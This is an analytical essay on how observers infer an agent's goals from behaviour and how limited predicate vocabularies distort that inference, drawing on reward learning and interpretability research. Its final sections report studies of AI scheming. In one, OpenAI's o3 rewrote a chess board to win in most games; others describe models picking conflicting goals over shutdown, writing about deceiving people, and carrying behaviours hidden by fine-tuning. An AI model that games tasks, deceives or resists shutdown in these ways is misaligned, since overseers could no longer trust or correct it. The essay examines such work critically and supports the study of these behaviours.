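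An observer who hasn't thought of shade has no reason to move it to test its effect. They can still fit a model in one set of conditions and check its predictions in others, such as another room, season or time of day. This test is more demanding than a check on the original data because the model wasn't fitted to the new behavior. What varies also depends on the weather or the building, so the test relies less on the observer's imagination.

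If the predictions fail, the observer can look for the cause by undoing some of the changes. Suppose eight things differ between two rooms, and only one difference matters. Restoring four of them shows which half contains the cause, and two more rounds identify it. The observer can move an object back without having a predicate for it. But this works only for things that someone can notice and control, and it takes longer if several differences matter together.

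When the demonstrator is a person, the intervention can be a question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person whose demonstrations move a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The paper's model gives each feature its own β, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of this β and the feature's weight, and that product is zero whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (zero weight) or wasn't paying attention to it (zero β). Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the robot needs new evidence.

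One program looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. To judge how much variation is normal, it simulates robots that pursue each feature and robots that ignore it. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions led to more accurate rewards than random questions or additional passively collected demonstrations.

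Merker and colleagues call the question a "causal intervention", and it distinguishes indifference from inattention. But the robot can ask only about features on a list that comes from domain knowledge or a language model. If the list had no feature for the distance to a person's body, the robot could not ask about it.

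## Adding or learning new predicates

If a feature is missing from the vocabulary, an observer can add it. Bayes' theorem and temporal logic both allow the vocabulary to change, and the proofs that some goals are inexpressible hold only until someone extends the list. If an observer of the grid adds "shaded" to the predicates A and B, the agent's goal becomes expressible, and a few more mornings of observation will reveal it. A defender of goal inference can therefore object that the fixed list is only a convenience.

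Researchers have tried to extend the predicate vocabulary by having a person teach the missing feature, a program work out labels from raw states, or a language model propose new features. A neural network can also replace the vocabulary entirely. All of these methods make more goals expressible, but they need information that the behavior alone does not supply.

### Teaching a feature

Haug and colleagues, who introduced the teaching risk, also give an algorithm, TRGREEDY, for reducing it. The teacher knows the true weights w and the map M through which the learner sees the features, and has a fixed set of features it can teach, such as the extra sensors an engineer could install in a car. Each round has three steps.

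1. For each teachable feature, the teacher calculates what the teaching risk would be if the learner could see that feature too.
2. The teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk most, as a new row of M.
3. The learner trains a new policy to match the teacher's demonstrations, which it now sees through the larger map.

Suppose the true weights on three features are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the learner sees none of the features, so the risk is 1. The teacher can teach the first feature, the third, or the sum of the second and third. Teaching the first would lower the risk to 0.75, the third to 0.94 and the sum to 0.71, so TRGREEDY starts with the sum. It then teaches the first feature, which lowers the risk to 0.24, and finally the third, which lowers it to zero because the learner can now subtract the third feature from the sum to get the second.

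Haug and colleagues tested this on the same kind of grid as in their other experiments, with 70 teachable features. TRGREEDY consistently did better than choosing features at random. Another method simulated the learner's training with every possible new feature and picked the one that led to the best performance. It did slightly better than TRGREEDY but took far longer and required the teacher to know how the learner learns.

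If the teacher could teach any combination of features, the best choice would be w itself, which would reduce the risk to zero in one step but amount to telling the learner the true reward. Even if the teacher must choose from a restricted set, calculating the risk requires w, so TRGREEDY cannot help an observer who is trying to find out what an agent wants.

People often know what they care about but can't write it as a formula. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach a robot new features by moving its arm. When someone pushes the arm and the estimated β indicates that the listed features explain the push badly, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person guides the arm from a state where the new feature is strongest to one where it is weakest. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they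 start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away.

The person never has to give a number. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace of 31 states provides 31 × 30/2 = 465 comparisons. The program trains a neural network φ on these comparisons, using

P(s has a higher value than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Extra terms favor solutions in which all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds φ to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and updates the weights.

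Using a real robot arm, an expert taught distance from a table and from a laptop well with only four traces each. A more complicated feature, which penalized passing between two objects, needed more traces and was learned only roughly. In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds also taught three features. Their features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of an untrained network.

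But the researchers had told these participants which features to teach, whereas in ordinary use the person has to recognize which feature is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier version of this work, argues that someone who has just corrected a robot should know what they were correcting. This is reasonable for a person pushing a cup away from their body, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less so for an abstract feature such as comfort, which a person may not know how to demonstrate. They also expect features with sudden jumps to be cumbersome to teach. Yes-or-no predicates all have such jumps, since "the fork is in place" is false for most of a trace and then abruptly becomes true.

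Feature traces also require a cooperative teacher, and an observer cannot ask the CoinRun agent to demonstrate which feature of the right-hand end of a level it is pursuing.

### Learning labels from raw states

When no one can provide the labels, an observer may be able to infer them from the behavior. Suppose a warehouse robot travels back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point. From a cell midway between them, it heads for one or the other depending on where it has been. An observer can infer that something along the route changed the robot's goal.

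Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, turn this idea into a method that recovers a labeling function and a reward machine together. The observer knows the raw states, the effects of each action and the agent's *history policy*, which gives the probability of each action given the current state and the path that led to it. The observer does not see rewards, labels or the reward machine's internal states, which the paper calls nodes.

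The agent's choice depends only on its current state and current node. If two paths lead to the same cell but the agent acts differently after each, the paths must have led to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of paths a *negative example*.

They then write the search as a *satisfiability problem*, a list of yes-or-no unknowns with constraints on their values. With 16 cells, four labels and four nodes, there are 64 unknowns of the form "this cell has this label" and 64 of the form "this label takes the machine from this node to that one". The main constraints are:

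- Each cell has exactly one label.
- From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
- The two paths in every negative example end at different nodes.

A standard solver then looks for assignments that meet all the constraints.

The observer cannot examine infinitely long paths, but Shehab and colleagues prove that paths of up to |S| × u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. They prove this by running the true machine and a candidate side by side.

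1. At each step, there is a current state, a node in the true machine and a node in the candidate. These three can combine in at most |S| × u² ways.
2. On a longer path, some combination must occur twice. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences leaves both machines at the same final nodes as before.
3. If a candidate violates a negative example with long paths, the same cuts shorten both paths to at most |S| × u² steps. The true machine still ends at the same two nodes, so the agent still acts differently after the two paths, and the candidate still wrongly puts them at the same node.
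4. A candidate that satisfies every negative example up to this depth therefore satisfies all longer ones too.

For 16 cells and four nodes, the sufficient depth is 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 9 was enough in the experiments. In one task, a robot patrolled four areas of a 4 by 4 grid in a fixed order. The program found 36 solutions, which all grouped the cells correctly and differed only in how they numbered the labels (six ways) and the nodes (six ways). In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, it found 12 solutions, which also differed only in numbering.

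These results are impressive given how little information the program had, but the computation was heavy for a grid of 16 cells. At depth 9, the patrol task produced over 414 million negative examples, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore tried a version that chooses which paths to ask about. It looks for pairs of paths that about half of the remaining candidates send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes, so that a negative example would eliminate about half of the candidates. This version needed about 292,000 negative examples at depth 13 and half the computing time.

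Some ambiguity remains no matter how much behavior the observer sees. Shehab and colleagues call two labeled reward machines *policy-equivalent* if their optimal policies lead to the same history policy. An observer can't distinguish them from any behavior in that environment, just as an observer couldn't distinguish "top half" from "top-left quadrant" when a wall closed off the rest of the top half.

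The method also learns labels only from behavior that depends on memory. An agent that always heads for the nearest shade acts the same way in a given cell regardless of how it got there. Its behavior therefore provides no negative examples, so every labeling of the cells satisfies the constraints. A later step fits rewards to the labels, but these rewards cannot explain the behavior exactly if the labels group shaded cells with unshaded ones.

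Shehab and colleagues present the method as a foundation that is not yet ready for practical use. It assumes a finite set of states and exact knowledge of the history policy, but a real observer would have to estimate that policy from a limited number of runs.

### Proposals from language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so it can suggest features that a researcher forgot. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use one to extend a feature list. Their program, ALGAE, first finds the best path under its current reward. It then gives GPT-4o this path and the human demonstration, and prompts it to name a feature that explains the difference and write code to compute it. Inverse reinforcement learning then fits the reward weights. ALGAE repeats these steps until its path is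 close enough to the demonstration.

One test used a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The table shows how well each method did when the relevant object had moved since the demonstration. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model writes the whole reward | Reward learned from the full raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
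| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE was clearly the best method for the laptop feature. But for distance from a person, the feature missing in the earlier coffee experiment, it did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration.

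The test also gave ALGAE advantages that an observer would not usually have. To decide when to stop, the program compared the two paths using the true features, including the one that was supposed to be missing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person could judge the robot's behavior instead. The prompts also described the cup as fragile and included the positions of the laptop and the person, so the missing feature was a simple calculation from labeled numbers that the language model already had.

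Peng and colleagues also note that ALGAE works only if the language model's expectations agree with the behavior. This assumption is safer for a person carrying coffee than for a trained agent. For example, a language model might well suggest that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin.

Sapora and colleagues, whose language model writes reward functions as code, rely less on such expectations. In their experiments, the model gets no description of the task, only states from expert and random runs, and it writes functions meant to give the expert states higher rewards. The program shows the model the states that each function scores wrongly so that it can correct the code. The program also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's runs to the random ones as negative examples, in case they reveal new mistakes.

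This approach finds rewards that nobody listed, but it can still attribute behavior to the wrong feature. On CoinRun's training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would separate expert states from random ones about as well as a reward for getting the coin. Training an agent on the wrong reward would not reveal the error, because an agent that reached the end of those levels would also get the coin.

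Roboticists call the automatic creation of new predicates *predicate invention*. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses pretrained vision-language models to learn symbolic models of the world, and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also combines predicate invention with pretrained models. Roboticists usually invent predicates for planning, which requires predicates that describe what a robot's actions change, such as whether a drawer is open. Predicates invented for planning may not include those that a person's goal depends on.

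A program can also predict an agent's behavior without naming a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many short Python programs that might have produced the observed behavior, then weight them using Bayes' theorem. Their method was up to 50% more accurate than the methods it was compared with, and it predicted human players' moves in a grid world about as well as people did. But the programs describe routines, such as carrying toys to chairs. For the agent in the shade, "go to the top-left quadrant and stay there" would predict its behavior very well until the shade moved. Any program that the language model does not propose still has a posterior probability of zero.

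### Translating the goals people invent

One can find out how large a vocabulary ordinary goals require by collecting some and trying to write them down. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other toys. They translated the games by hand into a formal language. Each translation is a program that combines predicates, such as "the agent holds a ball", with time operators, such as "once" and "until", and calculates a score from a record of play.

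The language covers 98 of the 106 games (92%) left after removing duplicates and games that broke the rules. Of the other eight, six were set aside as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex. One of these two referred to the game's own controls, and the other described several games or levels.

This figure is flattering because the researchers started with an existing planning language and extended it whenever a game contained something it could not express. A harder test would be to finalize the language before collecting new games.

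By their counts, the 98 programs contain 126 distinct structures, such as "the agent holds some object", and half of these appear only once. Those single appearances make up about 12% of all occurrences, so the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough guess of 12% for the chance that the next occurrence will be a new structure. Many new structures would only recombine existing predicates, but some would probably need new ones.

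Even a predicate in the language may lack a working labeling function. The program that scores the games omits a few rare predicates that were too complex to implement, so it would miss some successes. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that an abstract goal such as doing well in school has an obvious translation.

To show how odd people's goals can be, Davidson and colleagues cite the case of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every spot in a grocery store's parking lot. An observer who recorded only how close he parked to the entrance would have seen no pattern, but a predicate for "has parked here before" would have revealed one quickly. They suggest using their goal programs as a prior for Bayesian goal inference, which they describe as a substantial long-term challenge.

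### Neural networks in place of features

A neural network can compute a reward directly from the raw state, so nobody has to list features. A large enough network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but many of these functions fit the same behavior. If someone demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop, the network might learn to reward curved paths instead of distance from the laptop.

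Bobu and colleagues compared such a network with their method of teaching features. They gave the network carefully chosen demonstrations and more data than their own method received. When one feature was missing from the list, teaching that feature still led to a more accurate reward than the network learned, at every amount of data they tried. The network's errors did not consistently shrink with more demonstrations, and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received.

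When both methods had to learn a reward from scratch, the network eventually did well if the reward depended only on height above the table. It did worse than the taught features when the reward combined two or three features. However, the network was no longer reliably worse when beginners taught the features using a simulator.

These experiments used at most 30 demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might remove the network's disadvantage. Results from Sapora and colleagues suggest that it can. One of their comparison methods, GAIL, trains a network to distinguish expert behavior from the learner's and rewards the learner for behavior the network classifies as expert. On a simulated walking task, GAIL scored 790 with 10 expert runs and 1,982 with 200. The reward code written by language models scored 2,072 or 2,229, depending on the model. On a humanoid robot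 task, GAIL with 200 runs scored 6,521, while the code scored at most 5,921.

A language model can produce as many responses as an observer wants, so the amount of data may be less of an obstacle. Beigi and colleagues reconstructed a neural reward from responses, and it correlated closely with the true reward. But more data of the same kind does not separate features that always occur together, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

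### What a larger vocabulary costs

The simplest complete vocabulary for the grid has one predicate per cell. It can express all 65,536 sets of cells, but it gives an observer no reason to expect anything about a cell the agent has not visited.

Suppose the shade covers the four cells of the top-left quadrant, and the observer has seen the agent in three of them, ten times in total. The table shows the probability that two unvisited cells belong to the goal, assuming every non-empty expressible set was equally probable beforehand.

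| Vocabulary | Fourth cell of the top-left quadrant | Bottom-right corner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0.1% |
| One predicate per cell | 10% | 10% |

The observer with only A and B makes the right prediction because no set that can be expressed with A and B separates the four cells. The observer with 16 predicates cannot tell the fourth shaded cell from the far corner. A prior that favored compact sets would help, but someone would have to choose it, just as someone chose A and B. If the grid gained a fifth row, B would still apply to it, but none of the 16 predicates would.

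Shehab and colleagues note that one label per state is always enough for their method. Allowing that many labels guarantees that the right labeling is among the candidates, but it also makes the search very large. Even with four labels and the first cell's label fixed, the other 15 cells can be labeled in 4¹⁵ (about a billion) ways.

A larger hypothesis space generally needs more evidence. An observer needs the equivalent of four yes-or-no answers to pick one goal out of 16. They need 16 answers for the 65,536 sets of cells, and 4,096 for goals about sequences of three cells. Merker and colleagues face the same growth when their robot works out which features a person neglected. The robot considers every subset of the features, so each new feature doubles the number of hypotheses, and 20 features give over a million. They therefore use a language model to narrow the list, but this could remove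 a feature that matters.

More expressive candidates are also harder to check. A person can read a formula over three predicates and notice that it requires the fork before the spoon. People can also read reward code, but a long program may contain a condition that matters only in situations nobody has tried. Nobody can read a neural reward this way.

Learned labels also have no names. In the patrol task, a label is a number attached to a group of cells, and nothing in the solution identifies the group as a room, a cold area or a place with coffee. A person has to name the group, and may choose a name that fits the observed cells but implies more than the agent responds to.

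Finally, the raw state is also a vocabulary that someone chose. Any predicate, program or neural network that takes only the raw state as input has the same value in two situations with the same raw state. The proof about label traces therefore applies again, with raw states in place of labels. The state of Bobu and colleagues' robot included the positions of its joints and of nearby objects and the orientation of its hand, but not temperature. No number of feature traces could therefore have taught the robot to keep hot coffee further from people than cold coffee.

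Researchers may also narrow the raw state to make learning possible. Bobu and colleagues had difficulty training features on positions and orientations together because of misleading correlations between them, so they reported results for networks that received only one or the other. This worked because they already knew which kind of information each feature needed.

Moving shade poses the same problem. If the raw state is only the agent's cell, a labeling function must give each cell a fixed label, so it cannot track the shade as the sun moves. An observer could fix this by adding the sun's position or a camera image of the ground to the state. The observer can apply the new predicate to old records only if those records already contain that information.

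## Reading human concepts into a trained agent's goals

The grid example defines its agent as wanting shade, but we can't settle a trained agent's goal by definition. Suppose engineers reward a robot whose only sensor is a camera for standing in the shaded parts of a garden, and it learns to do so almost every time. It may have learned to respond to some property of the image that usually goes with shade and has no name in English. An observer whose vocabulary includes "shaded" will still confidently infer the goal "be in the shade".

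An observer can come to describe such a robot in human terms in three steps.

1. People choose predicates that matter to them. "Shaded" is on the list because the engineers care about shade.
2. The method has to answer in those predicates. It returns the best formula over the list, whatever the robot responds to.
3. People take the formula as a description of what the robot represents. They start to say that it "wants shade", which suggests that it has a concept of shade and would recognize shade under an awning.

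This is *projection*, reading one's own concepts into the agent. It is easy to miss because the program, rather than the observer, selected the formula from many candidates. The formula therefore feels like a discovery about the robot, even though every candidate was made of the observer's own predicates.

### Three claims a formula can support

Someone who infers "be in the shade" might be making any of three claims.

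- The *local claim* is that the formula predicts what the robot does in the conditions where people have watched it.
- The *general claim* is that it also predicts what the robot does in other conditions.
- The *internal claim* is that something inside the robot represents shade and guides its movements.

Suppose the robot actually seeks ground that looks dark to its camera. Each morning the observer puts the robot beside a randomly chosen cell and records whether it enters.

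| Kind of cell | Shaded? | Does the robot enter? | Share of cells in the garden | Share of cells in a paved yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil under a tree | Yes | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Sunlit grass | No | No | 68% | 40% |
| Wet paving in the sun | No | Yes | 1% | 30% |
| White gravel under an awning | Yes | No | 1% | 20% |

The goal "be in the shade" correctly predicts the robot's choice for 98% of cells in the garden but only 50% in the yard. To establish that it predicts well in the garden, the observer only needs to watch more mornings there. About 300 would be enough to estimate the 98% figure to within 1.6 percentage points.

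Those 300 mornings would provide little evidence about the yard, because only about six of them would involve wet paving or white gravel, and the observer could easily dismiss those six as slips. Testing the general claim requires trials in which shade and its rivals do not coincide, as is often the case in the yard.

The internal claim needs a different kind of evidence. A second robot might have a thermometer and seek cool cells. If shaded cells are cooler in every test, "be in the shade" will predict its behavior in all of them, though nothing inside it represents shade. To support the internal claim, an investigator would have to find a part of the robot whose activity follows shade even where shaded cells are not cooler, then change that activity and check that the robot moves as if the shade had moved. The second step is needed because the robot might register shade without using it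 to steer.

Some ambiguity would remain even then. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both fit everything the linguist could observe. An observer can tolerate this ambiguity because the two readings lead to the same predictions. The paper also describes an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. That error matters because the classifier would presumably also label a dog in the snow "wolf".

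### Distinctions people have not named

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that trained systems normally use distinctions people have no word for. They expect that even when a machine's concept seems to match a human one, such as the sentiment of a text, the two would differ on close inspection. But they assume this difference, so their case depends on examples.

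AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Earlier researchers had found traces of familiar concepts, such as king safety, inside chess programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people but learnable. They turned each concept into a set of chess puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, before and after a learning phase.

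All four grandmasters solved more puzzles afterwards, according to the version that Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) published in *PNAS*. They call the study preliminary, and with four participants it is hard to rule out practice as part of the reason for the improvement. But if the result holds, some of the best players in the world had been missing concepts that AlphaZero used. A list of predicates written by these champions would have left those concepts out, and an inference method using that list would have had to explain AlphaZero's moves with familiar concepts such as king safety. The grandmasters could also learn the missing concepts, so humans can sometimes understand a concept that they have no name for.

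In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the change, but a neural network put them in the wrong class. For example, it classified a dog as a cat. They labeled each altered photograph with its wrong class and trained a new network on the collection. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats and dogs.

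Researchers have since made networks more resistant to such changes. Rane and colleagues report that the resistant networks also base their decisions on parts of the image that make more sense to people. So a network's reliance on invisible features depends partly on its training. Hewitt and colleagues expect some of this reliance to persist, noting that adding one meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a language model's answer.

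Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words to avoid reading human concepts into a model. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. They also taught a language model new words by adjusting only the numbers that represent each word until prompts containing it had the desired effect. One word controlled the length of answers, and another stood for the model's own concept of a good answer.

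A familiar name can mislead. Researchers labeled a feature inside a small language model "God", but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

The observer could mark the gap in the vocabulary with a new word, "shade-M", meaning whatever the robot treats as shade. This would discourage anyone from assuming that the robot will go under the awning. But "the robot seeks shade-M" is true by definition and predicts nothing until someone finds out by experiment which cells count as shade-M.

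### The case for shared concepts

The robot may be an unrepresentative case, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many distinctions that people have found worth naming. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the view that models will therefore come to share our concepts as they grow, and that the remaining differences will disappear. They reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. These positions are partly compatible, because a model could learn nearly every human concept and many others as well.

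One way to look for shared concepts is to compare how two systems arrange the same items internally, for example whether both represent "wolf" as closer to "dog" than to "snow". Rane and colleagues caution that a similar arrangement does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do. Two robots could both represent shade as close to trees and far from noon, even if one seeks shade and the other avoids it.

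More direct evidence comes from research on individual *neurons*, the units inside a network that each output a single number. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most researchers were largely mistaken in thinking that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, the paper estimated that about 90% in one open language model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how heavily weak responses are weighted and on what counts as "one thing". The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, now seem to have one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

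In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These findings make it more plausible that people can understand what trained systems represent, but they are weaker evidence that people's first list of predicates will contain the right concepts. The best-known "mixed" neuron, in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before noticing that they share a V shape. "V-shaped" is an ordinary human concept, but researchers had been describing the neuron by naming objects. Cammarata also found over a hundred neurons in this network that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which apparently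 nobody had noticed. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, calls "deception" a useful "initial frame" whose building blocks probably have a finer structure.

The description of a neuron can also depend on whether one looks at the inputs that activate it or at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output, whether the text is about the Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention John.

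Even a complete list of a network's readable neurons would supply only a vocabulary for describing its goals. A neuron for V shapes, for example, does not show whether the network seeks V shapes, avoids them or only detects them. A goal is a particular combination of predicates that the system acts to bring about. The grid's two predicates allowed only 16 combinations, but five independent predicates would allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

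Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The number of neurons to consider together is also growing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

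The distinction between local and general claims applies to neurons too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had research agents write plain-language descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped produce new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion word fragments, which is a harder test than recognizing familiar examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) replies that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The blogger would like to see the same tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because people most need explanations when a model does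 something new.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the work closest to goals. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models' behavior about as well as trained methods do, which is the kind of intervention the internal claim requires. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that fine-tuning, a further round of training, had given a model. This is encouraging, but the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart from before fine-tuning. If a goal developed during a model's original training, there would be no such earlier version to compare.

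### Apes, language and scheming

People have read human abilities into other agents before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have combined words to name something new.

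The psychologist Herb Terrace shared the excitement until he recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and a "sentence" of 16 signs turned out to be a string of repeated requests for an orange. The record fitted a duller explanation, that the animals kept signing more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Earlier researchers had not compared this explanation with their own, so in effect they had tested only one.

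Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on AI models up to mid-2025. They argue that researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and describe their results in terms that imply beliefs and desires. In many experiments, researchers give a model one goal, let it discover a conflicting one, and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. This sounds sinister when the conflict is between completing a task and shutting down, but a model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after learning that another is better. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the apparent scheming comes from the scenario the researchers chose.

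A predicate can also be too broad. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models "know" when people are testing them, because the evidence is only that models can sort transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations. A network can likewise distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

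Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that AI systems could scheme, and they answer several objections they expect.

One objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. The reply is that the importance of an outcome should not change how researchers assess the evidence. That is right about what to believe, but weaker evidence can still justify precautions. People reasonably leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even if they think it is probably a false alarm.

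Another objection is that some models write about deceiving people in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. Summerfield and colleagues call this evidence suggestive but point out that the written reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer.

They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly. This weakens the comparison considerably. A careful negative result about one model may be out of date within months, whereas Terrace's negative result about apes is still useful fifty years later.

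The comparison is also limited because more cautious language would stop researchers from crediting a model with a human goal it lacks but would not help them notice a goal that no human word describes.

### The intentional stance

Summerfield and colleagues treat the *intentional stance*, the habit of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, as a source of bias. Daniel Dennett, who introduced the term, defends it as a strategy that is justified when it improves predictions. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on the same standard. Using the stance doesn't require finding parts of the system that match those beliefs and desires, so it can support the local and general claims without supporting the internal one.

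The garden robot is a fair test of this defense. It enters 31% of the cells in the garden, so an observer who attributed no goal and always guessed "it won't enter" would be right 69% of the time. An observer who assumed the robot wants shade would be right 98% of the time. By Dennett's standard, the attribution is justified there, even though the robot is responding to something else. In the yard, the robot enters 40% of the cells, so always guessing "it won't enter" is right 60% of the time, while predictions based on the shade goal are right only 50% of the time. A follower of Dennett should then drop the attribution, but the observer learns this only after the robot is in the yard.

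The observer might also try to keep the shade goal by attributing to the robot the false belief that wet paving is shade and white gravel is sunlight. This explanation predicts every choice in the table, as does "it seeks ground that looks dark".

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes a similar case, in which a drinks machine built to accept American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin that it cannot tell apart from them. In the United States this looks like an error, but if the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins, accepting them becomes its function. Dennett argues that nothing inside the machine determines which coin it is "really" detecting. Similarly, calling the robot's choice of wet paving a mistake may reflect only what the engineers wanted from it.

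The two descriptions can still lead to different predictions. If the robot wants shade and has misjudged the paving, it should leave once it has better information, such as a reading from a light sensor it has already learned to use. If it seeks dark-looking ground, the sensor should make no difference. The engineers need to know which description is right, because a better sensor would fix the robot's behavior in the first case, but they would have to retrain it in the second.
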